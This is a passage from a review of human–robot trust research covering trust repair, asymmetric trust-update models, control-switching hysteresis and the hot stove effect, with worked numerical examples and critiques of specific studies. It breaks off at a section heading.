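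Other experiments do compare robots that try to repair trust with robots that don't. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviews earlier work and lists three studies in which a robot's apology restored trust and three in which it didn't. Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was so small that Esterwood considers it of no practical use. The apology alone is therefore unlikely to account for the whole 44%, although a sad face and a spoken apology together may do more than the average repair.

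The effect of a trust repair may also depend on the person's attitude towards robots. In their 2022 experiment, Esterwood and Robert found that attitude significantly changed the effect of promises, but not of other repairs. In the facial-expression study, the five participants with the most negative attitudes trusted the robot even less after it apologised in the delivery task. Several of them said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would rather have the robot act than apologise. This evidence is weak because the groups had only five people each.

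A robot can act on that preference by trying again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots restored more trust by correcting their mistakes unprompted than by waiting for permission or doing nothing. The results from the videos of failures followed by success also suggest that trying again helps restore trust. The tangram results are less clear, because correcting a failure did not earn the robot significantly more trust than admitting it and asking for help. But the tangram robot's response to one failure still significantly affected trust after the next failure, two puzzles later.

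### Repeated failures

Esterwood built a virtual warehouse to study what happens when a robot apologises and then fails again. A person and a robot process ten boxes together. The robot picks a box and presents it, and the person checks whether its serial number matches the one on a display. The robot breaks trust by presenting the wrong box, and the team loses time and a chance to score.

After three such failures, none of the four strategies had fully restored the robot's perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. The first three did restore its perceived benevolence, which fits the warmth participants felt towards the apologetic four-legged robot. In the 2022 experiment, where Esterwood and Robert measured trust after each failure, repairs made a significant difference only after the second failure.

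This work doesn't establish that trust is lost for good after three failures. In the University of Michigan's news item about it, Robert draws the lesson "three strikes and you're out", and Esterwood warns that robots may lose trust in a way that can't be recovered. But the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so they couldn't follow its fall or recovery, and the robot didn't have a long run of good work after its third failure. If the robot presented the wrong box three times in ten, it was 70% reliable, and people were right to rate its ability below that of a faultless robot.

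### Warranted trust or a higher rating?

A repair message that raises trust ratings is a success if the aim is to restore the old rating. If the aim is warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how well the robot will now perform, the message should raise trust only as much as its evidence about the robot justifies.

Suppose the supervisor of the grocery arm thinks there is a 50% chance that the technician's repair worked. The arm apologises after every failure, whatever the state of its sensor, so the apology should leave the estimate at 50%. If the arm then runs a self-test that 90% of repaired arms and 20% of faulty arms pass, and reports a pass, the supervisor should be 82% sure that the repair worked. As before, a repaired arm completes 99% of easy picks and a faulty one 70%, so the supervisor would need to watch four or five successful picks to become equally sure without the self-test.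 An honest explanation can therefore justify a fast recovery of trust, though a false or scripted one can produce the same recovery without justifying it.

By this standard, it is hard to count the 44% and 38% as repaired trust. The robot did no work between its failure and the rating after its apology, and nobody fixed anything. The apology showed that the robot had noticed its failure, which is useful because a robot that detects its errors can call for help. But it gave no reason to expect that the next brick would arrive. Participants seem to have understood this, since they raised their ratings of the robot's manners much more than their ratings of its competence.

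Repairs may have a small average effect partly because of how these experiments are designed. In most of them, the researchers decide in advance when the robot will fail, so its apologies and promises don't predict what it will do next. A participant who ignores a promise after seeing the robot break an earlier one has learned correctly. People might respond more to apologies and promises that did predict the robot's behavior.

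An experiment could separate the two by having half the robots work properly from then on after a failure, while the other half stay faulty. In one condition, every robot would give the same apology. In another, each would run a self-test and truthfully report the result. A repair message that restores warranted trust should raise trust in the working robots and lower it in the faulty ones before either group attempts another task. If trust rose equally in both groups, supervisors of the faulty robots would be worse off than if the robots had said nothing.

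## Which mathematical models capture fast loss and slow recovery?

Lee and Moray's trust transfer function is linear, so it can't represent trust falling faster than it recovers. To allow for this, some researchers give failures more weight than successes as evidence, and others use one equation while the robot does well and another while it does badly. Either change lets a model produce a sharp fall and a slow recovery, but the model won't necessarily forecast people's trust better than a symmetric one.

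### Extra weight for failures

Guo and Yang give each person a running total of good experience, $\alpha$, and bad experience, $\beta$. Predicted trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, as it is for the unbiased learner, but the two kinds of outcome can count for different amounts:

$$\text{success: } \alpha \to \alpha + w^s \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \beta \to \beta + w^f$$

The model estimates four numbers for each person: the two weights and the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

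Suppose an operator starts with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, and a failure counts twice as much as a success ($w^s = 1$, $w^f = 2$). The robot fails once and then works every time. The last column shows the same operator with equal weights.

| Event | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Trust | Trust with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Failure | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1 success | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
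| 2 successes | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 4 successes | 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 8 successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The extra weight makes the fall deeper and doubles the number of successes needed to undo it, from four to eight. In general, the number needed to bring trust back to a level $T$ after one failure is

$$n = \frac{w^f}{w^s}\cdot\frac{T}{1-T}$$

Trust moves in smaller steps as experience builds up, but this number stays the same.

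These shrinking steps suit a robot whose reliability never changes, which is the case Guo and Yang assume, but they are a poor fit for a breakdown. If a robot has worked 90 times out of 100, an operator who weights every outcome equally trusts it at 0.90. If it then fails every time, the model's trust value takes 80 failures to fall to 0.50, and few people would take that long to lose that much trust.

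In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid and, after each ship, estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. The original experiments had found that the aid's latest performance had a large effect on these estimates, and they raise this as an objection to Bayesian models that count old and new experience equally.

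The delta rule, one of the alternatives that Strickland and colleagues consider, avoids the problem by giving recent outcomes more weight. It applies the simple inertia rule to single successes and failures. If trust moves a larger fraction of the way toward the latest outcome after a failure than after a success, the rule becomes asymmetric, much like the model of Li and Steyvers. At constant reliability, trust under this asymmetric rule settles around the same average as in Guo and Yang's model with the same ratio of weights. The two models differ after reliability changes, because the delta rule responds as strongly to the thousandth outcome as to the first.

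Another alternative runs a fast and a slow delta rule side by side and switches to the fast one when an outcome is surprising enough. A failure by a reliable robot is much more surprising than a success, so this model can update faster after failures without a built-in difference between failures and successes. It would update faster after successes if the robot usually failed.

### How well the weighted model predicts ratings

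Guo and Yang tested their model on the 39 people who had worked with simulated drones. They predicted each person's trust ratings in turn, using data from the other 38 to estimate what people are typically like. The model also received that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of its mistakes, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation.

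Regular ratings account for part of this accuracy. The error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

Guo and Yang credit their model's success to two features that the linear equation lacks. Its changes in trust get smaller with experience, as most people's did, and its predictions stay within the scale. Neither feature requires weighting failures more than successes, since a model with $w^s = w^f$ would have both. Guo and Yang didn't test such a model, so their result doesn't show that the extra weight on failures improves prediction.

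### A different equation for bad performance

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models trust in a robot that clears a table. Each new level of trust is the current level multiplied by one coefficient, plus a second coefficient and some random variation. Both coefficients depend on whether the robot picked up the object, failed, or a person intervened. For example, if a success closed 5% of the gap between trust and 100, and a failure removed 20% of trust, an operator's trust would fall from 80 to 64 after one failure and need 12 successes to recover. Separate coefficients for interventions are useful because a person who stops the robot never finds out whether it would have succeeded.

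Williams and colleagues extend this idea to performance that varies continuously. With $T$ for trust from 0 to 100 and $P$ for performance relative to expectations, their model is

$$T_{k+1} = \begin{cases} A_-T_k + B_-P_k + G_- & \text{if } P_k < 0 \\ A_+T_k + B_+P_k + G_+ & \text{if } P_k \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

- $A$ is the decay term, the share of trust carried over to the next step. The further it is below 1, the faster trust moves.
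- $B$ is the gain, the change in trust for each unit of performance.
- $G$ is a constant push at every step.

Further equations keep trust on the scale when it comes within a tenth of a point of either end.

Fifty-one unpaid volunteers supervised a simulated ring of robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. A slider set the size of the ring. A wider ring searched faster but detected survivors less well. Participants also solved subtraction problems for points. They pressed to report whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to the first full session and tested it on the second.

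Performance in this setup is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a long-term rate, so the setup measures trust after a lull in the search rather than after a failure. The supervisor may have caused the lull by choosing the wrong ring size. The printed formula also divides the long-term average by two, so performance counts as bad only when the recent rate drops below half the average. Each report moved trust by five points in either direction, so a participant could record a large loss only by reporting it several times.

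### Reading the three clusters

Williams and colleagues fitted one model to all participants, then sorted the participants into three clusters by their decay terms. The table gives the reported coefficients.

| Group | Share | $A_-$ | $A_+$ | $B_-$ | $B_+$ | $G_-$ | $G_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 24.2 | 8.88 | 0.220 | 0.258 |
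| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 | −2.72 | −4.78 | 0.932 | 0.275 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 | 0.971 | 202 | 114 | 0.456 | 2.04 |

The model for all participants is nearly symmetric. Its decay terms are equal to two decimal places, and its gain is only about a fifth larger for bad performance than for good.

Williams and colleagues call the pessimistic cluster "quick to lose, slow to gain" because its trust decays faster in bad spells than in good ones. But the decay term gives only the speed of a change, and the other terms help determine its direction. If we ignore performance, a member of this cluster with trust at 50 gains 0.33 points per step in a bad spell ($0.988 \times 50 + 0.932 = 50.33$) and 0.13 in a good one. Under the same assumption, a bad spell lowers trust only when trust is above about 78.

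The negative gains make this worse. They mean that better results lower predicted trust within a good spell, and worse results raise it within a bad spell. A third of people are unlikely to react this way. More likely, their trust reports followed the search results too loosely for the fit to get the direction right.

In the ambivalent cluster, which is the largest, the gain for bad performance is 2.7 times the gain for good performance. By that measure, the cluster shows fast loss and slow recovery, even though its decay terms are almost equal. Williams and colleagues take the difference in gains as a reason to keep the switched model. The cluster labels would probably be different if they had sorted people by gain.

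The shares don't match the number of participants either. No whole number out of 51 gives 59.2%, but 29, 16 and 4 out of 49 give almost exactly the reported figures. Two people seem to be missing from the clustering, and the optimistic cluster has four people. Williams and colleagues stopped at three clusters because a fourth would have produced groups of one.

In the second session, the cluster models had lower errors than the model for everyone, and two also beat the models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models had fitted quirks of the first session. However, they compare the largest error in each group, and the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 49. They also report no test against an ordinary linear model, so they haven't measured the benefit of switching equations.

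### Inferring trust from interventions

Both kinds of model need ratings to tune them to a person. OPTIMo, which Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes in detail, also learns from what the supervisor does. It keeps a probability for each possible level of trust and updates these every few seconds:

1. It shifts the probabilities up or down according to how well the robot has just performed.
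2. It checks whether the supervisor took over. Low trust, a recent fall in trust or an outside reason (such as a new target) makes a takeover more likely.
3. It raises the probability of the trust levels that best explain this behaviour, along with any button presses for trust gained or lost and any ratings.

Xu fitted the model to 21 people who supervised a simulated drone following roads and coastlines. For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 in each three-second step of good performance, fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed, and fell by 0.0089 in each further step of failure. At these rates, and with a slightly larger first gain on recovery, trust would take about 21 seconds to recover from a 15-second failure. The asymmetry is mild and comes from a linear rule with a constant downward drift.

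The same person's takeovers depended strongly on whether trust was rising or falling. Xu's coefficients imply that, at a trust of 0.5, this supervisor would almost certainly take over if the drone was failing, but would almost certainly leave it alone if it was doing well and trust was rising. The effect lasts only while trust is changing, because the model predicts a takeover when trust is steady at 0.5.

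When Xu predicted trust ratings from later sessions, OPTIMo had an error of 0.12 if updated once per session and 0.16 if updated every three seconds. An equation like Lee and Moray's had an error of 0.14 when fitted to everyone together with extra information about performance, but 0.27 or more when fitted to each person separately. OPTIMo came last in Guo and Yang's comparison, with an error of 0.139, but they had removed the supervisor's interventions from its data, so much of its value probably comes from observing the supervisor.

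A driver can take over suddenly even when trust falls gradually. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, use a symmetric linear rule for trust and similar rules for perceived risk and workload. Their modelled driver uses the automation if trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or if perceived risk is below a personal threshold. Trust can therefore fall gradually until one more small drop makes the driver switch the automation off. They fitted the model to 16 people in a driving simulator and checked it against the same drives, so they haven't yet shown that it predicts new behaviour.

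### Believers, disbelievers and oscillators

Guo and Yang also sorted their participants into three types: disbelievers, whose trust stays low; Bayesian decision makers, who follow the Beta model closely; and oscillators, whose trust swings widely. They sorted people by their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and by the model's error in predicting their trust. An oscillator is therefore someone whose ratings the model predicts badly, for whatever reason. Neither measure captures whether trust falls faster than it rises.

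*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people. A drone advised participants whether to send an armoured vehicle into each of 100 houses before a soldier. The vehicle protected the soldier but took extra time, so Bhat and colleagues counted advice as a success if following it brought a better immediate result than ignoring it. The Beta model's error was 0.127, well above the 0.072 in Guo and Yang's data.

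The best figures on the trust dynamics types come from *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). The study's 130 participants steered a circle with a joystick while an automated detector, which was right 62 to 70% of the time, warned them of people in drone photographs. The table gives the average weights for each type.

| Type | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
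|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 (70%) | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 (19%) | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 (11%) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

On average, a failure counts more than one and a half times as much as a success. In the largest group, however, successes count slightly more than failures. The disbelievers make up a fifth of the participants but account for almost half of the total weight on failures. Without them, successes would count more than failures on average.

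This differs from Guo and Yang's drone data, in which most people gave failures more weight than successes. The detector failed more often than those drones did, and people who expect failures may give each one less weight.

The starting values matter as well. A person with the average values for a Bayesian decision maker starts at a trust of 0.64 and ends at about 0.66 after 100 trials with a detector that is right 66% of the time. A small prediction error is easier to achieve when trust changes this little. A disbeliever with average values starts at 0.18, before the detector has made any mistakes, so most of that distrust does not come from the detector's failures.

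Disbelievers checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers didn't detect significantly more threats, and they steered worse, so their total scores were lower.

Chung and Yang tested 28 personal characteristics and found that seven differed between the types. Disbelievers expected less of automation and tended to be more neurotic. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (imagination and wide interests) and belief in distinct gender roles. With so many tests, one or two differences would be likely by chance, and none of the seven would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Bhat and colleagues also found that disbelievers have lower expectations of automation and that they are less extraverted than oscillators, so these two differences deserve more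 confidence.

A decision tree based on the seven characteristics identified people's types with 70% accuracy. That is no better than labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, which would have been right for 91 of the 130 people. Chung and Yang point out that the tree did fairly well at identifying disbelievers and oscillators, all of whom would be mislabeled by that simpler method. But they chose the characteristics using all 130 people, including those they later used to test the tree, so it may be less accurate for new people.

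Other researchers have classified people differently. Chung and Yang describe a driving study by Liu and colleagues that divided participants into confident and sceptical groups. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly after a violation and regained more of it.

### Average curves and unseen data

Average trust can fall quickly and recover slowly even if no individual's trust does. Suppose ten operators watch the same robot fail, and each one's trust drops from 80 to 40. The robot then works perfectly. One operator's trust returns to 80 after the first success, another's after the second, and so on. Each operator regains trust as abruptly as they lost it, but the average falls 40 points at once and then climbs four points per trial because the operators recover at different times.

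People may behave like this. In one of the models that Strickland and colleagues compare, which they call "if it ain't broke", a person keeps an estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then changes it in one jump. They fit each model to individuals because averages can mislead when people learn in different ways. An average can also make recovery look incomplete. If half the operators return to 80 and the other half stay at 40, the average curve levels off at 60, even though no operator is at that level.

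No study has yet shown that asymmetric models predict unseen ratings better than symmetric ones. Guo and Yang's model outperformed a linear equation, but the two differed in several ways, so asymmetry may not explain the result. Williams and colleagues compared switched models only with each other. Li and Steyvers report that their model, with its separate learning rates, matched 75% of people's judgements, but they compared this with the 50% expected from guessing rather than with a symmetric model.

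A direct test would fit Guo and Yang's model twice to the same people, once with free weights and once with equal weights, and compare the prediction errors on later trials. It should also include a forecast that repeats the last rating, since many people's trust barely changes.

Data from a machine that breaks down and is then repaired would be more informative than data from a machine of constant reliability. In one of the ship experiments, the aid started at 90% reliability, dropped to 70, 50 or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90% for the last 80. Researchers could fit a symmetric and an asymmetric delta rule to each student's estimates up to the repair and see which better predicts the recovery.

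## Does asymmetric trust by itself cause hysteresis in who has control?

A model of trust predicts who controls a robot only if it includes a rule for switching. Even with such a rule, fast loss and slow recovery of trust may not produce hysteresis. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, combine asymmetric trust and hysteresis in a single diagram. They start from the loop that describes how iron stays partly magnetised after the magnetic field around it weakens, and replace magnetisation with trust. They then make trust change more on the way down than on the way up. A small switching model can show whether the loop depends on this asymmetry, which their proposal can't do because it has no equations or data.

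### Unequal steps alone

The following model is an illustration made up for this purpose. It doesn't come from the literature, and nobody has fitted it to data. The supervisor of the grocery arm has a level of trust $T$ between 0 and 1, which changes after every pick they see:

$$\text{success: } T \to T + 0.05\,(1-T) \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } T \to 0.7\,T$$

Each success closes 5% of the gap between a supervisor's trust and full trust, and each failure removes 30% of the supervisor's current trust. This asymmetric delta rule gives a failure six times the weight of a success. The rises and falls in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* suggested that failures weigh only about 10 to 30% more than successes, so this supervisor is probably much harsher than most people. If asymmetry alone can cause hysteresis, it should do so here.

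One failure lowers the supervisor's trust from 0.80 to 0.56. The next two successes raise it to 0.58 and then 0.60, and it takes 16 successes in a row to get back to 0.80.

Trust settles, on average, where the expected gains and losses cancel. If the arm succeeds with probability $p$, that happens when

$$0.05\,p\,(1-T) = 0.3\,(1-p)\,T$$

which gives a resting level of

$$T^* = \frac{0.05\,p}{0.05\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}$$

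At 90% reliability, $T^*$ is 0.60, whereas a supervisor who closed the same fraction of the gap after both outcomes would settle at 0.90.

The table gives the resting level at several reliabilities, and the number of picks in which average trust covers half the distance to it.

| Reliability | Resting trust | Picks to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 6.6 |
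| 90% | 0.60 | 8.9 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 10.7 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 12.9 |

Trust changes faster when the arm is unreliable, because failures are more frequent and each one changes trust more than a success does. If a fault cuts reliability from 99% to 50%, half of the eventual loss of trust occurs within four picks. After a repair, the supervisor needs about 13 picks to regain half of the lost trust. The model reproduces fast loss and slow recovery, as well as low trust in an arm that usually works.

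Asymmetric trust by itself doesn't produce lasting dependence on the past. Suppose two supervisors watch the same robot arm, one starting with a trust of 0.95 and the other with 0.20. Every success multiplies the difference between them by 0.95 and every failure multiplies it by 0.7, so no sequence of outcomes can keep their trust levels apart. After 50 picks with five failures, the difference has shrunk from 0.75 to about 0.01.

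The slow-cycle test leads to the same conclusion. Suppose reliability falls from 98% to 80% and then rises again, changing by one point every ten picks. When it passes 90%, average trust is about 0.64 on the way down and 0.57 on the way up. If reliability changes by one point every 100 picks, the two values nearly match, at 0.604 and 0.596, so the difference is only lag.

### Adding two thresholds

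Now suppose the supervisor takes control when trust falls below 0.60 and gives it back when trust rises above 0.70. Suppose also, for the moment, that the arm displays how it would pick each item even while the supervisor is using the joystick, so the supervisor can judge the arm on every item, no matter who picks it.

If trust follows its average behaviour, the robot can keep control as long as its resting trust is at least 0.60, which requires a reliability of at least 90%. The supervisor can keep control as long as resting trust is no higher than 0.70, which holds up to a reliability of about 93.3%. Between these two reliabilities, either can stay in control. At 92%, for example, trust settles at 0.66, so a robot whose reliability has fallen to 92% keeps control, but one whose reliability has risen to 92% does not regain it. This remains true however slowly reliability changes, so it is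 hysteresis in the strict sense.

The asymmetry isn't what causes it. If a failure counts $w$ times as much as a success, trust settles at a threshold $\theta$ when reliability is

$$p = \frac{w\,\theta}{1 - \theta + w\,\theta}$$

The next table applies this formula to the same two thresholds.

| Weight of a failure, relative to a success | Robot can keep control from | Human can keep control up to | Width of the range |
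|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 2 | 75% | 82.4% | 7.4 points |
| 6 | 90% | 93.3% | 3.3 points |

The gap between the two thresholds causes the hysteresis. If both thresholds were 0.60, there would be no hysteresis, whatever the weight on failures. The asymmetry determines the range of reliabilities over which hysteresis occurs. With equal weights, resting trust equals reliability, so the range runs from 60% to 70%. Extra weight on failures moves the range up and makes it narrower.

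That could still matter a good deal in practice. Few companies would use a robot arm that drops a third of what it picks, so a range between 60% and 70% might never apply. But many robots may succeed 90 to 93% of the time, and an operator who loses a lot of trust after each failure would shift the range to that level.

### When one failure is enough

These ranges describe average trust, and actual trust fluctuates around the average. One failure lowers a supervisor's trust from 0.66 to 0.46, which is below the switch-off threshold of 0.60, even though the average stays above it. A single failure makes the supervisor take control from the robot whenever trust is below 0.857, since 70% of 0.857 is 0.60. Two failures in a row do so at any level of trust.

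A robot that has just regained control will therefore lose it again if it fails too soon. Trust in the robot is a little over 0.70, and it has to complete about 15 picks without a failure before it can fail once and keep control. A robot that succeeds on 92% of picks has a 29% chance of completing those 15, and one that succeeds on 99% has an 86% chance.

Control can also return by luck. If the supervisor can judge every pick, 24 successes in a row will lift trust from zero to above 0.70, and even a mediocre arm will eventually have such a run. With steps this large, either controller can persist only for a while before control passes to the other. In the long run, the share of time each side has control depends only on the arm's reliability, not on who had control at the start.

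Smaller steps make the two states last longer. If a success closed 0.5% of the gap and a failure removed 3% of trust, the resting levels and the range would stay the same, but a failure at a trust of 0.66 would lower it by only 0.02. Three failures in quick succession could still take control away from the robot. How long a controller stays in control therefore depends on the size of each step relative to the distance to the threshold, which a plot of average trust doesn't show.

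### When the evidence stops

So far, we have assumed that the supervisor can judge the arm while working the joystick. Now suppose the evidence is mode-dependent, meaning that trust changes only while the robot has control.

The arm fails once when trust is 0.80. Trust drops to 0.56, and the supervisor takes over. A technician then repairs the arm so that it would never fail again. A supervisor who could see the arm's planned picks would need to see eight successes before trust rose above 0.70 and control went back to the arm. If the supervisor sees no successes, trust stays at 0.56 and the arm never regains control.

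This lock works at any reliability, including 100%. Based on average behaviour, either side can now keep control at any reliability from 90% to 100%. With equal weights, the range would be wider, from 60% to 100%. The lock also no longer needs two thresholds. With a single threshold of 0.60, a trust of 0.59 is enough to lock the arm out.

Unequal weights bring the supervisor to the lock sooner. Starting from a trust of 0.80, an arm that is 90% reliable has a 52% chance of losing control for good within its first seven picks, because a single failure among them is enough. If each failure removed only 5% of trust, it would take six failures in a row to bring trust from 0.80 to below 0.60. Even at 99% reliability, two failures will eventually come close enough together to make the harsh supervisor stop using the arm for good, typically after several hundred picks.

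Trust recovers if the supervisor still gets a little evidence about the repaired arm. Suppose the shop has the arm do every tenth pick, regardless of how much the supervisor trusts it. The eight successes needed to end manual control then take 80 picks, and the 16 needed to bring trust back to 0.80 take 160. Recovery is ten times slower than if the arm did every pick, but the resting level is unchanged, so the range shrinks back to 90 to 93.3%.

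The supervisor has to see a fair sample of successes and failures, though. If an alarm signals every failure but the supervisor notices only one success in ten, each failure effectively counts 60 times as much as a success. An arm would then need to be about 99.3% reliable before average trust reached 0.70.

Unrein and colleagues avoid the lock by assuming that the person has to keep working with the system, which they say makes it possible to overcome distrust. Hysteresis in their account would have to come from something else. They suggest that trust resists change more the longer it has stayed at one level. If this resistance only slowed the change, the result would again be lag, but if it blocked the change completely, trust could stay wherever it had been.

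### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study organisations have known about this mechanism for longer. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect. People and firms repeat what went well, so they stop trying options that looked bad at first, including some that were better than they looked. Denrell and March offer this as an alternative to explanations of caution based on people's character. Similarly, a supervisor may keep a robot arm parked for months without being stubborn or unusually afraid of failure.

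They also point out that slower or less precise learning, which weakens the effect, gives unlucky options another chance but keeps people with bad options for longer. A supervisor who waits for a third failure before taking over will stop fewer good arms by mistake, but will also leave faulty ones running for longer.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends the argument to people who use an option less without giving it up. Suppose many supervisors each watch a robot arm that is 80% reliable make two picks. Those who see two successes watch ten more picks, and the others watch only one more. If each supervisor then estimates reliability as the share of picks that succeeded, the estimates average about 74%, even though nobody gave failures extra weight. The average is too low because supervisors with a bad start see only one more pick that could correct their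 estimate, while those with a good start see ten.

Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low whenever a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. This also holds for people who give recent outcomes more weight, as the supervisor in the switching model does. An ideal Bayesian learner's beliefs are correct on average, but in the standard case with normal distributions, more than half of such learners end up too pessimistic. The bias in simple averages disappears with enough further observations. This agrees with the example of the arm that does every tenth pick (its numbers are invented), where having little evidence delays the correction but doesn't prevent it.

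An experiment on trust between people supports this. In *Why So Cynical?*, published in *Psychological Science*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who always learned how the stranger would have behaved were less cynical than those who learned it only after choosing to trust. The experiment changed only the feedback, so it is good evidence that missing feedback keeps distrust going. But each stranger was a new person, so the result is about people's view of strangers in general, and a supervisor working with one particular arm may learn differently.

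### Gao and Lee's model

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) combines most of these pieces in one model. Decision field theory describes a choice as a preference that shifts while a person considers the options, until it crosses a threshold and the person acts. The original theory covers single decisions, and Gao and Lee extend it to a sequence in which the operator's choice of controller determines what the operator sees before choosing again.

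The model goes through five steps at each moment $n$.

1. The operator updates a belief $B$ about the automation's true capability $C$. If they can see how it performs, the belief moves toward the truth:
$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_1}\,(C_{n-1} - B_{n-1})$$
If they can't, it drifts back to the belief they started with, $B_0$:
$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_0}\,(B_0 - B_{n-1})$$
A large $b_1$ means that the display conveys performance poorly. A large $b_0$ means that the drift is slow.
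2. Trust follows belief, with some random noise $\varepsilon$:
$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n + \varepsilon_n$$
3. Self-confidence $S$ follows the operator's belief about their own manual capability in the same way.
4. Preference is the difference between the two:
$$P_n = T_n - S_n$$
5. An operator who is using the automation switches to manual control when $P$ falls below $-\theta$. One who is in manual control switches back when $P$ rises above $\theta$.

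Step 2 is the simple inertia rule with noise added, and the two thresholds are equally far from zero. Nothing in the model gives extra weight to failures.

The model still has hysteresis. Without noise, and if the operator can see both capabilities, preference settles at the automation's capability minus the operator's manual capability. Either controller can stay in control as long as this difference is between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. Gao and Lee found that a $\theta$ of 0.27 suited their data. If the operator's manual capability is 0.70, the automation's capability can therefore be anywhere between 0.43 and 0.97 without causing a change of controller.

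Noise weakens this effect a lot. Gao and Lee set $\theta$ at only 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise added to preference at each step. When the two capabilities are equal, preference is below $-\theta$ about 5% of the time by chance, so the operator won't stay with one controller for very long.

### What the fit does and doesn't support

The data came from an earlier experiment by See with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Twenty-four people worked through four-minute trials. Some heard continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard noise unrelated to it. Increasingly large faults affected either automatic or manual control over ten trials on one day, and the other type of control over ten trials on the next. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared the share of each trial that simulated and real operators spent in automatic control.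 The model accounted for 74, 77, 77 and 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

Some of the model's settings were chosen to fit these same data, so the percentages don't measure how well it would predict new operators. Changing one setting at a time is more informative. In the condition with the 79% fit, removing the threshold cut the fit to 6%, and raising the threshold to 0.7 cut the fit to 4%. Removing the inertia of trust, by setting $s$ to 1, lowered the fit only to 77%. The fit therefore depends on having a threshold of about the right size, and hardly at all on trust changing slowly.

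This is because most real operators spent either all or none of a trial in automatic control, whereas without a threshold, noise makes the simulated operators switch modes constantly. The fit is therefore evidence that people don't switch back and forth within four minutes. It is harder to tell whether past control matters for longer, because every trial reset control to automatic.

A rule with a single rate also followed the average trust ratings fairly closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. Gao and Lee didn't try separate rates for rises and falls, so the close fit doesn't show that people's reactions were symmetric.

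### Seen and unseen automation

Because the reset meant that operators saw the automation at the start of every trial, Gao and Lee's fitted model assumes they know its capability at all times. A separate simulation, not backed by human data, compares this case with automation that operators can judge only while they use it.

In that simulation, the automation is better than manual control when it works and worse during a fault. Some simulated operators can always see the automation, and others can see it only while using it. Both groups abandon it at the same pace, but after the fault ends, those who can always see it go back to it sooner, while the others are more likely to remain in manual control.

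Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why some experiments found prompt recovery and others didn't. Their example of slow recovery, Lee and Moray's pump experiment, is weak because at least one of the pump faults lasted for several trials. A delay in switching back, like the one Chiou and colleagues mention from Desai's driving experiments, could also result from plain lag or two thresholds, so we can't identify the cause from a delay alone.

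In the model, an operator who can't see the automation drifts back to their starting belief, so when they return to it doesn't depend on how good it is. For example, an operator with a self-confidence of 0.60 switches back only once trust exceeds 0.87. Suppose they started with a belief of 0.90, and a fault has lowered both belief and trust to 0.30. With Gao and Lee's value of 50 for $b_0$, and no noise, they will try the automation again after about 150 steps, even if nobody has repaired it. If its capability were back to 0.90 and they could see it through the more informative display ($b_1 = 2$), they would need seven steps.

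An operator who began with a belief of 0.80 would never reach 0.87 without seeing the automation, however well it now worked. The initial belief, $b_0$, would therefore determine whether the operator returns to the automation. The experiment offers little support for this, since varying $b_0$ barely changed the fit, and in the fitted model $b_0$ affected only beliefs about manual control. Still, it seems plausible for someone who thinks "it used to be good, so I'll give it another try".

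### Trying a robot one distrusts

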